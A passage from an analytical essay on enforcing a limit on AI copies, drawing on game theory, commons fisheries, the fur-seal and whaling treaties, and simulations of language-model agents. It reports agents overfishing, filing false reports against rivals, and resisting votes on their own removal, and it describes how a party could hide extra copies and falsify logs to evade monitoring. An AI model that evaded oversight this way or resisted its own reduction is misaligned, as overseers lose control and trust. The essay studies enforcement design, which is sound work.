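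For a copying limit, the world's total electricity use would resemble the market price, because it could suggest that someone was cheating without showing who. Separate meters at each party's data centres would provide evidence about each one. The parties could then move part of a suspect's quota to the others for a while, without raising the total number of copies. Honest parties would sometimes lose quota through bad luck and would need the patience to accept it. Wolitzky notes that the less informative the signals are, the more patient the parties must be.

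Large groups need targeted punishment much more than small ones do. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) starts with a case without errors, in which one public signal that somebody has cheated can keep any number of players honest. Once each player makes occasional mistakes independently of the others, the information the group needs grows in proportion to its size. If the group can only punish everyone together, the patience it needs grows exponentially with its size, which rules out collective punishment for any reasonably large group. This is because some errors happen in every period in a large group, so one more violation hardly changes the chance that the group fails a test. A test that honest groups almost never fail would avoid constant punishment, but a single violator would almost never change its result.

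Sugaya and Wolitzky also find that random audits make nearly the best possible use of limited information. If an audit never misses a violation, the parties could reach q = 1/9 by auditing 111 of the 1,000 each period. With a 1% error rate per audit, they would make about one false accusation per period instead of ten. Reaching q = 1/2 would take 500 audits and produce about five false accusations.

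Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a real cartel that monitors and punishes its members one by one, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers. It has more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90% of Canadian maple syrup. The cartel monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can eventually lose their farms. But it has the government's approval and can take members to court, so the example shows only that targeted enforcement can work on this scale with a state's support.

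### Who pays for the punishment

Collapse has the advantage as a punishment that nobody has to volunteer to impose it, because if everyone else is copying freely, each party does best by copying freely too. Targeted punishment spares the innocent, but someone has to carry it out and accept the resulting loss.

Suppose that stopping a violator is worth 2 to each of ten parties and uses up resources worth 5 from whichever party does it. The group would have a net gain of 15, but a party that acts alone would have a net loss of 3. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because a party enjoys it whether or not it helped to provide it. Even if acting used up only 1, each party would rather leave the work to another.

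One solution is to treat refusing to punish as itself a violation. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, a party shut out of the agreement forever loses 18. So it will accept a net loss of 3 from punishing if the others have at least a 1-in-6 chance of noticing a refusal and would shut it out for refusing. The same rule would apply to anyone who failed to punish the refuser. False alarms complicate this, since a party may refuse because it honestly doubts the accusation. If only one accusation in 21 is true, that doubt is reasonable, and the others can't easily tell it from an excuse.

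Wolitzky describes evidence that people find it easier to punish members of their own group. Miguel and Gugerty studied the minutes of school committee meetings in rural western Kenya. In ethnically diverse areas, the committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with school fees, and the schools had less money and worse facilities. Wells in these areas were also in worse repair. Miguel and Gugerty attributed this to people having the contacts and mutual obligations needed to sanction members of their own ethnic group but not others. Similarly, clans of copies might discipline their own members strongly but do little to discipline other clans, which is the kind of enforcement a copying treaty would need most.

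Reporting a violation can also harm the accuser. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and a study of sales in 2006 and 2007 found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. Parties to a treaty can't use this solution directly, because each could be an accuser or a violator. They might protect accusers by keeping reports anonymous, though that would also make false reports less risky to file.

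Paying parties to enforce the limit may not be enough in a large group. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that voluntary contributions to a public good fail in large populations when some members will never contribute, whatever the others do, even if the group can direct money to contributors. Enforcing a copying limit is also a public good, so a treaty with many parties would probably need a way to penalize those who never help.

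### Parties who rarely meet again

A party that expects to deal with a violator only once can't punish it later, but *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how others can. In one version of the model, each player knows only what has happened to it. Each player cooperates until a partner cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Those partners do the same, and cheating spreads until it reaches the original cheat. Players who foresee this have a reason not to cheat first.

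Wolitzky explains that the breakdown spreads exponentially, so cooperation can survive in surprisingly large groups. But if each party meets one other per round, the number affected can at most double each round, so reaching 1,000 parties takes at least ten rounds. By then, a violator that doubled its copies every round would have grown a thousandfold. This contagion could restrain the violator only if the parties met much more often than the violator doubled. The contagion would also spread uncontrolled copying to everyone, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

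Errors are another weakness, because a single false alarm could start the breakdown. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* observes that classic models like Kandori's leave errors out. Glenn Ellison later modified the strategies so that cooperation restarts from time to time, which lets a group of fixed size keep cooperating despite rare mistakes. But Wolitzky reports that the modified version also fails if each player has even a small chance of being someone who always cheats. In a large anonymous group, one more cheater barely changes what anyone sees, so nearly all ordinary players cheat, since they face no consequences.

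Kandori's more general solution gives every player a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes according to known rules. A seller that has never dealt with a violator can then check the violator's label and refuse to sell it chips. If the rules also downgrade anyone who trades with a violator, refusing a sale protects the seller's own standing, which reduces free-riding.

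Agents could spread the labels themselves, without a central register. Wolitzky describes a model in which partners who meet tell each other what they know about everyone else's standing, and this gossip is enough to restore cooperation under fairly mild conditions. Digital minds could pass on such records with almost no effort. But the method only works if a label stays attached to the same party. A violator that could return under a new name would escape its bad reputation, and one that could pose as many parties might spread false gossip about its rivals.

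### Enforcement across space

The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light-years away. If a party there broke the limit, the evidence would take at least 4.2 years to reach enforcers on Earth, and their response would take at least as long to travel back. The violator would have at least 8.4 years before a response from Earth could affect it.

This delay can defeat deterrence even when detection is certain. With the payoffs used above, no detection probability deters a party whose δ over the delay is below 0.5. A party with an annual δ of 0.9 has a δ of about 0.41 over 8.4 years. A party would need an annual δ of at least 0.92 to be deterred. A violator that started with 1% of the enforcers' compute and doubled it every year would also have more than three times their compute by the time the response arrived. Enforcers would probably have to travel with the settlers or arrive before them.

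Parties that keep to a copying limit also have more to lose when there is unclaimed territory. Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is about a race to colonize space. In Assadi's summary, settlers who use all their resources to copy themselves and claim more space gradually outcompete the rest. A party that delayed claiming a star system because of the limit could lose it for good. A violator that got there first might keep it even after the agreement collapsed, so the collapse would take away much less of what it had gained.

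Enforcement might eventually become unnecessary because distance would protect every party. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Some writers suggest that groups with other values could compete as hard as everyone else until then and pursue those values afterwards. Assadi is unsure whether people would be willing to put off most of what they cared about for that long. It is also doubtful that minds that copy and edit themselves throughout the competition would still want a limit if they won.

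## Fishers and AI agents that police a shared stock

The repeated-game model assumes that parties will watch one another and act on what they see, as some fishing communities do every day. Their problem resembles that of enforcing a copying limit, because each fisher gains by taking more than their share but all lose if everyone does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, described how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey dealt with this problem themselves.

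### The rotation at Alanya

Alanya had about 100 inshore fishers, many of them in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they fished wherever they liked. They competed for the best spots and sometimes fought over them, which raised their costs and made each boat's catch hard to predict. Members of the local cooperative, which included half of the fishers, then spent more than ten years working out rules by trial and error. They arrived at these:

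1. Each September, the fishers list everyone with a fishing licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
2. They also name and list every usable site, spaced so that the nets at one site don't block the fish from reaching the next.
3. They draw lots for their starting sites.
4. From September to January, each fisher moves one site east every day. From January to May, they move west.

The fish migrate through the area in one direction in autumn and return in spring, so the rotation gives every boat an equal chance at them.

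It also makes cheating easy to catch. Suppose a fisher with a poor site goes to a good one instead. The fisher whose turn it is will almost certainly be there early, and will lose a good day's catch by giving way. Nobody has to search for the cheat, so the detection probability is close to 1 at any site worth stealing. The person who confronts the cheat also gets most of the benefit, which largely solves the problem of who bears the burden of punishment. The other fishers help because they want the same support on their own good days. Ostrom reports only a few violations, which the fishers settled at the local coffeehouse.

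Kaivanto (2018) models lotteries for fishing sites as a correlated equilibrium, in which a random draw assigns each player an action and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. At Alanya, a fisher who ignores the draw either meets another fisher at a good site or moves to an empty site that nobody else wanted.

The Turkish state supported the fishers' rules but didn't police them. A national law gave cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", which made the rules look legitimate. The fishers also signed the list of sites each year and left it with the mayor and the local gendarme. Ostrom thinks officials could hardly have written the rules themselves, because mapping the sites took years of fishing there. The state could presumably have stepped in if a dispute turned violent, but parties to a copying limit would have no outside authority to do that.

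The rules also assign fishing sites for each day without capping the catch, so a boat may take whatever it can at its site. A copying limit on this pattern would rotate turns on shared computers. A party that found its machines busy when its turn began would know at once that someone was cheating. But a party could also run extra copies on chips that the others didn't know about. Those copies would harm everyone a little, by lowering wages and shifting power, but no one would arrive for a turn and find them running. So Alanya's easy detection would work only for hardware that the parties already share.

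### Mawelle, where new nets earned new turns

Ostrom considered Alanya's arrangement fragile because it doesn't limit how many people may fish. She thought that if many more people wanted to fish there, Alanya could end up like Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka.

Mawelle's fishers launched half-mile-long nets from a beach with room for only two nets at a time. They took turns in a fixed order, under an elaborate rule that gave every net a chance at the best times and places. The rotation worked well when there were about 20 nets, each divided into eight shares. One share then earned 1/160 of the year's catch. But turns belonged to nets, so a family could get more turns by making another net. If two sons inherited one share and split it, each would get 1/320. If one of them joined seven other people in making a new net, there would be 168 shares, and each brother would get 1/168. The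 new net would nearly double the brothers' earnings and reduce everyone else's by about 5%.

A 1933 law limited nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32. Nobody enforced the limit, the price of fish soon rose sharply, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. A second limit, of 77, held better, although people could still occasionally add a net by offering officials enough. In the 1960s, two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers kept the new nets out for a while by restarting the rotation before those nets had their turn. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, when 20 or 30 would have been enough, and each was used seven times a year on average.

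Through most of this, people kept to the rotation. Paul Alexander, who studied Mawelle for two years, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village had a good deal of other violence. So a community can share turns peacefully and still fail to control the number of people claiming them.

This seems to me a closer parallel to copying than Alanya is.

If each mind gets its own quota of compute, a clan can claim more by making copies, just as families at Mawelle claimed more turns by making nets. A fixed quota for the whole clan removes that incentive, as long as the clan can't split and rejoin as several parties. Independent parties would have no officials to bribe, but also no neutral register of the original members.

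### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared irrigation systems, forests and pastures that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with fisheries and water projects that had failed or looked fragile. She drew eight principles from the lasting ones. It is no surprise that those cases fit the principles, but none of the failures met more than three. She called the list speculative, and it came from a small set of cases. A copying limit would meet some of the principles much more easily than others:

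1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. The parties could list large data centres, but hidden chips and clans that split would blur both boundaries.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Neighbouring irrigation systems in Spain had different rules, and only the one with a large reservoir auctioned its water. A compute cap would have to change as chips and software improved.
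3. A say for the users in changing the rules. If every copy had a vote, copying would win votes, so the parties would probably have to vote as parties.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them. Spanish water guards kept part of the fines they collected. Inspectors could keep some of the chips they found, though this would also reward false accusations.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
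6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A week-long hearing would be fast for a human court but slow against a violator with idle chips.
7. Outside governments that accept the users' right to organize. Independent agents have no government above them, but an AI agent's owner might overrule an agreement that it had made.
8. For large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones. Clans could police their own copies and then one another, but the Kenyan school committees suggest that policing other groups is the harder part.

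Ostrom found that the lasting systems used graduated sanctions, with surprisingly low penalties for a first offence. Even a low penalty shows the offender that someone is watching, and so that other people's violations will probably be caught too. It also limits the harm done by an honest mistake, which matters when many accusations are false. A copying limit could likewise start with a small fine, but because a violator could grow exponentially, the other agents would need to shut down the extra copies immediately. Otherwise the violator could have time to reach breakout.

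Ostrom thinks most users follow the rules on the condition that most others do: "I will if you will". They monitor to learn how many others comply, so even an inspection that finds no violations is useful to the person who made it. The same could hold for a party deciding whether it is safe to keep its own copies within the limit.

But the lasting systems had advantages that digital minds may lack. Their populations were stable, and people expected their children to inherit the same land, so they cared about the distant future. A party that can copy itself at will doesn't have a stable population. The largest system also had only about 15,000 users, and every system lay within a single country.

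### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

A field case can't show which of its rules caused the outcome. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested two likely causes, communication and punishment. In each round, volunteers divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one. Each token put into the shared investment lowered its average return per token, as an extra boat in a fishery lowers the average catch. The researchers measured each group's gain from the shared investment as a share of the maximum possible.

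Groups that could neither talk nor punish achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. A single discussion raised this to a little over half, and repeated discussions to nearly three quarters, although the agreements weren't binding. In other groups, players couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine someone. They used the shared investment better than groups with neither option, but after fees and fines they ended up with less than a tenth of the possible gain. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines did best, with about nine tenths after those costs.

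A later experiment, in which people collected tokens in a shared virtual landscape, also suggested that communication works better than penalties (*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, Phys.org, 2010). For copying limits, this suggests that the parties should agree on a shared plan before they build a system of punishments. But the volunteers were playing for modest sums, and none of them could become too powerful for the others to fine.

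### Language models in a simulated fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave a similar problem to AI agents. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. From a full lake, the five can safely take 50 tons, or 10 each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

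Of the 15 models they tested, most never kept the resource going for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. When the researchers stopped the more successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When they added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had spent three months settling on a norm, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Other researchers largely reproduced the original results in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, but all of these models are now far out of date.

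Newer models are more capable but still not reliably cooperative. *CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once. Defecting in a one-time game is in a player's self-interest, so failures to cooperate in repeated games are more worrying.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found such a failure. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled over time. Each copy had instructions to keep its own service running, and the copies couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When their needs exceeded the fastest possible refill by 20%, they drew it down, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had fallen below the level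 at which it refilled fastest, which hurt the copies later on. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested players would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before, so the copies behaved as if they valued future rounds less than that.

A clan of copies may be able to act as a single party, but running the same model did not make these four copies do so. They had separate goals, whereas members of the clans that Shulman describes share their aims and would presumably talk to each other. A clan probably needs both shared aims and communication before other parties can rely on it to control its members.

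### AI agents that punish one another

The agents in GovSim could complain about overfishing but had no formal way to stop it. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, also from ICML 2026, found that one greedy outsider could empty a simulated fishery in two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority vote could return the outsider's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it.

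For a copying limit, the closest equivalent of returning the catch is to shut down the extra copies and take the chips they ran on. That would undo only part of the gain, because the violator could keep whatever its copies had earned or discovered. Acting without delay should help here too, since extra copies can make more copies while the other agents deliberate.

AI agents don't always use punishment well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language models with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the models'. The models also tended to punish generous contributors more, which defeats the purpose. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained to reason at length often free-ride in such games. In that experiment,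 punishing cost one token and took three from the target, so each agent had a reason to leave it to the others.

Agents can also turn enforcement against their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings, including a fishery. Half of the agents in each group were bad actors, and at first any report removed its target. In the simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, agents trained on unrelated bad advice or insecure code filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

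In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported truthfully, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch. But when the researchers instructed the bad actors to win by any means, they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. Parties to a copying limit would have both motives, since they would want to stop real violators but would also gain if a false accusation made a rival lose its chips.

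Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent remedy gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that proved true, f is the number that proved false, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3, and the agent needs six true reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it is down to 1/6 and needs eighteen. Reports from agents with low reputations don't trigger a check until several of them accumulate. This method came first or second among the five that they tested in 11 of 12 settings. A simpler rule, which removed anyone whose report failed the check, sometimes did better but also punished honest mistakes.

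The experiment is only partly decentralized, because a separate language model checks the reports and the platform carries out the removals. Independent parties would need to agree on who checks the reports. They could compute the reputations themselves if they shared a record of past accusations and outcomes.

### When the agents' own numbers are at stake

None of these agents could reproduce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a population limit. Rehm let five agents in a GovSim lake write their own laws as short programs. The agents voted on each law, and the simulation then enforced it automatically. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if it ran out of both fish and savings.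 Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3.

When the lake could support everyone, self-made laws raised the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. The gain could still be chance, since it was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units while the five agents needed 35. Laws then made almost no difference:

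| Rules in the harshest setting | Runs that lasted without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a shared treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |

Giving one agent the power to pass laws did no better than giving voters more time to reason or some savings to share. This is mild evidence that such a group doesn't need a ruler, although the ruler also passed fewer laws than the voters did.

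Across all the settings with ordinary voting, about 17% of the agents' proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then put versions of one removal law to repeated votes. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named who would go immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Most voters who saw the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't missed it.

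Parties to a copying limit could use this, because they will sometimes have to reduce their numbers, for example when better software makes the old compute cap too loose. A rule for sharing out those cuts would probably be easier to adopt before anyone knows who will lose most. The parties would still have to carry it out later, when the losers know who they are and no simulation enforces the law.

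These results are weak evidence of what AI agents would want if their existence were really at stake. In the harshest setting, one added sentence about duty to the community led agents to approve their own removal 91% of the time, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%. This large difference suggests the agents were mostly responding to how the question was worded. Minds with lasting goals might be much harder to sway. Many of the tests also used small, cheap models, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

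The simulations make enforcement easier than in reality, too. In GovSim, everyone sees every catch, so nobody has to find hidden violations. Designers may also choose conditions in which rules have a good chance of making a difference. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), whose agents can punish one another and vote on norms, deliberately set its simulation near the boundary between cooperation and collapse.

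A better test would let agents use fish to create new agents, each with its own needs and perhaps its own vote. In Rehm's most generous lake, the sustainable catch of 50 units feeds seven agents, so five agents could not double even once without overfishing. The researchers could assign quotas to individual agents in some runs and to whole families in others, to see whether individual quotas repeat what happened at Mawelle. They could also hide the catches, so that agents had to give up resources for inspections. The experiment could show which rules fail even among agents that have little to gain by breaking them, but not how minds with lasting goals would behave.

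## Seal and whale treaties: one that held and one evaded in secret

At Alanya, a fisherman who cheated had to use someone else's fishing site, so the others caught him easily. Cheating is harder to detect on the open ocean, where hunters may go weeks without meeting anyone who would object. Two twentieth-century treaties tried to restrain these hunters. One protected the fur seals of the North Pacific for thirty years. The other set limits on whaling, but the Soviet Union left about a third of its catch out of its reports, and no other member formally accused it.

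### Why hunting seals at sea was ruinous

Northern fur seals spend much of their time at sea but breed on a few islands, mainly the American Pribilofs and the Russian Commander Islands. On land, hunters could pick out three-year-old bachelor males, which had the best pelts and which the herd could spare. Hunters at sea had much less choice. According to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, shooting a female killed three seals: the mother, her embryo, and the pup waiting on shore for her milk.

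Henry Wood Elliott, whom the US Treasury sent to study the Pribilof seal herd in 1872, estimated it at about four million animals. He thought hunters could take 100,000 bachelor males a year without harming the herd. By the early 1900s it was close to extinction.

The United States had first tried to stop seal hunting at sea by acting alone. It closed the eastern Bering Sea to sealers from every country and seized Canadian ships, but other countries' hunters kept working offshore. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024) recounts that the United States and Britain took the dispute to arbitration in 1893, but that this also failed to save the seals.

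### A ban that paid the hunters who stopped

In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. It banned hunting seals at sea in the North Pacific, except by indigenous people in canoes without firearms. Canada and Japan did most of this hunting, so they gave up the most. In return, the United States and Russia each promised Canada 15% of the skins taken on their islands every year, and Japan another 15%. Japan had a small herd on Robben Island and promised 10% of the skins taken there to each of the other three.

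The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be recovered later from their share of the skins. Canada and Japan might still have worried that the United States would reduce the harvest and, with it, their share. The convention therefore guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year from the American herd, or $10,000 in any year when the United States stopped commercial killing. The guarantee could lapse only if the herd fell below 100,000 seals.

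In *International environmental agreements reconsidered* (1995), the economist Scott Barrett explains why the convention enforced itself. The ban replaced a hunt open to anyone with one controlled by the countries that owned the breeding grounds, which had a reason to look after their herds. Hunting at sea was so wasteful that ending it left enough to compensate those the ban hurt. Each of the four countries had a strong reason to comply, because if the agreement collapsed, hunters would return to the sea and all four would lose. Barrett expects this to work only in small groups. Free riding is much harder to prevent among many countries, and he expects their cooperation to last only where it gains little.

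Barrett also describes a clause that let any member end the treaty nine months after an unresolved violation. The 1911 text has no such clause, and he seems to be describing its 1957 successor, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*. The 1911 treaty bound its parties for fifteen years, after which any one of them could end it for everybody with a year's notice.

The United States, Russia and Japan each agreed to patrol the waters around the herd that concerned it most. Any party's officers could seize a suspected ship on the high seas, but they had to hand it to its own country for trial. Ships from countries outside the treaty could still hunt, but the parties closed their ports to them and banned imports of any skin from the protected herds that lacked an official mark and certificate. The convention valued skins at London prices, which suggests how much of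 the trade an outsider would have lost. The ozone treaty later used trade restrictions for a similar purpose. Such restrictions work best when the members include most of the customers.

In 1912 the US Congress stopped sealing for five years, which NOAA credits with letting the herd recover. The protected islands eventually supplied nearly all the world's fur-seal skins. Barrett quotes Caldwell's 1984 judgement that, apart from the fur-seal treaty, arguably no conservation treaty negotiated before 1970 had made a significant difference to fisheries or wildlife.

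Japan left the convention openly. It gave the promised notice on 23 October 1940, in a letter that the American ambassador, Grew (1940), forwarded to Washington. The convention ended a year later, about six weeks before the two countries went to war. An embassy telegram in the State Department's records considered whether Japan wanted revenge for the American cancellation of a trade treaty or profits from sealing. But Japan had been asking for changes to the convention for years, and American import rules would probably have shut out skins taken at sea.

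### Paying parties not to copy

Parties to a copying limit could also pay those with the most to gain from breaking it. In the earlier repeated-game model, a party earns 3 per period under the limit and 1 after a collapse. If one party would earn 8 by violating alone, instead of the usual 5, deterring it at δ = 0.9 requires a detection probability of about 28%. If the others pay that party 1 per period until they catch it cheating, the required probability falls to about 19%, because getting caught would also end the payments.

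In the model, threatening a fine of 1 per period after discovery would deter the party equally well. But somebody would have to collect the fine, perhaps from a party that was by then dangerous, whereas the others can end a payment by keeping their money. A payment also gives a party a reason to join, which a fine for members doesn't. Offering a share of the skins ended sealing at sea after American arrests had failed to do so.

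Some of this would not apply to copying. Sealing at sea destroyed most of what it harvested, while extra copies do useful work, so parties may ask for much more to give them up. A party could also build data centres just to raise the price of leaving them idle. The seal treaty avoided this by naming the recipients and their percentages in advance. The payer would also have a motive to accuse the recipient falsely, since an accusation could save it money.

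### The Soviet Union's two sets of whaling records

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits, minimum sizes and seasons, and banned hunting some species. Each country reported its own catches, and nobody independent checked the reports until 1972.

The Soviet Union killed an estimated 180,000 or so whales that it did not report. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that it killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, though the paper's breakdown by species gives a gap of 177,130. *What's the catch?* (2015) puts the gap at 178,811. Part of the uncertainty comes from the North Pacific. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell) counts at least 190,183 whales killed there, or 195,783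 with an estimate for sperm whales in years without true records.

Most of the gap was in the Antarctic:

| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–1986 | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The Soviet Union reported killing nearly 8,000 more fin whales than it did. It could hunt fin whales legally, so the false reports probably helped it explain oil and meat from protected species.

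The Soviet government had accepted the IWC's limits, but its planning system gave whalers a reason to exceed them. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes this system, drawing on formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting their production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth. The ministry then often set the next year's target at the level they had just reached.

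Crews and scientists recorded each whale accurately, on a form they called its passport and in several journals. Every day or week, the whaling inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then prepared a false version for the outside world:

- They deleted protected whales or replaced them with legal species.
- They removed calves, nursing females and whales far below the minimum size.
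- They added half a metre or a metre to whales just below it.
- They left in a few violations to make the record look realistic.

The ministry in Moscow probably combined the fleets' figures before submitting them, to keep the total within the quota. The true records stayed secret.

A party to a copying limit could likewise falsify its server logs, and software could edit them instantly. Comparing the logs with electricity use would help, but the party might explain the extra power by reporting weather-forecasting jobs it never ran, much as the Soviet Union reported fin whales it never caught. A party's own count of copies is weak evidence if it also controls every record that could be used to check it.

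### Why the inspectors on board did not stop it

The IWC required each fleet to carry a national inspector. The Soviet inspector worked for the ministry that ran the whaling and spent months at sea with a crew whose bonuses depended on breaking the rules. One inspection team wrote in 1967 that its main task was to help the fleet meet its plan and to reduce violations. That September, after missing its August target, the fleet killed 126 protected right whales.

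Some inspectors did try to enforce the rules. In 1968 one cabled Moscow that the Vladivostok fleet was hunting bowheads, another protected species, and asked the captain to leave. The captain carried on for two weeks until the ministry ordered him to stop. The season's inspection report listed 869 illegally caught whales and 91 fines. The fines averaged about 73 roubles for each person punished, or 2% of an average whaling salary, far less than the bonus.

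Ostrom found that small fines can work among fishers and farmers who want the rules to survive, but the officials in charge of Soviet whaling wanted the violations. Inspectors could enforce the rules when those officials briefly wanted compliance. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a 1968 report from the Dalniy Vostok fleet. After Moscow sent a blunt telegram about undersized whales, the fleet's inspectors warned the captains, who became so careful to avoid nursing females that they caught nothing for three days. But the ministry also told the inspectors to do whatever the plan required, and the killing resumed.

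A clan's internal police would have the same weakness, since they would enforce the limit only if the clan's leaders wanted to keep it.

### Suspicion without a complaint

Other countries had plenty of reasons to suspect cheating. In two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic. The populations off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed, and the shore whaling stations had to close. Scientists had fired numbered tags into some humpbacks, and Soviet whalers returned two of these tags, claiming they had found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists the IWC asked to assess the stocks, saw that Soviet catches per unit of effort made no sense, and his committee left most of the Soviet data out of its analysis. This evidence didn't reveal the scale of the cheating, but it justified an investigation.

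Nobody formally raised the Soviet violations, partly because the IWC had no procedure for reporting another country. Norwegian whalers accused the Soviet Union among themselves in 1960, but Norway feared that a public accusation would make the Soviets leave the treaty. That fear is a serious problem for any agreement that depends on its strongest members staying in. The parties to a copying limit could make accusations less diplomatically sensitive by agreeing beforehand that certain evidence, such as an unexplained rise in power use, automatically triggers an inspection.

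The Soviet Union's public position was also misleading. In the 1950s its delegates supported lower catch limits and criticized countries that objected to them. The Norwegian whalers' explanation was that the Russians ignored the limits and saw them as restrictions on their competitors. A party that secretly makes extra copies would likewise gain from a strict limit, so its support for one would be poor evidence that it complied.

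False reports also led the IWC to make worse rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many small female sperm whales but reported mostly males. To protect the males, the IWC lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that whalers would take more females, which were already badly depleted. If a copying treaty set each year's limit from reported populations, hidden copies could lead to a similar mistake.

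### Observers from a country with its own secrets

Norway proposed an exchange of international observers in the mid-1950s, and the IWC put it into practice in 1972. The Soviet Union caused much of the delay. At various times its delegates wanted every whaling country to rejoin the convention first, or wanted a new division of quotas. They also asked that only observers from communist countries sail on Soviet ships.

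Soviet officials knew that observers would curb illegal whaling. Scientists on one fleet described a 1961 meeting in Moscow where participants were told that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet Antarctic fleets were taken illegally. They expected those whales to disappear from the catch if observers came. Norwegians had sailed on the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic for its first two seasons, and its illegal catches began only in the third.

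The Soviet Union used the delay to catch far more whales than its quota allowed. The IWC measured Antarctic catches in units of one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. In 1968–69 the Soviet fleets took 2,674 units against a quota of less than 1,000. The large-scale illegal hunting stopped after 1972. Shrinking whale populations probably explain some of the change, but the fleets were still taking more than twice their quota in the last season before the observers arrived.

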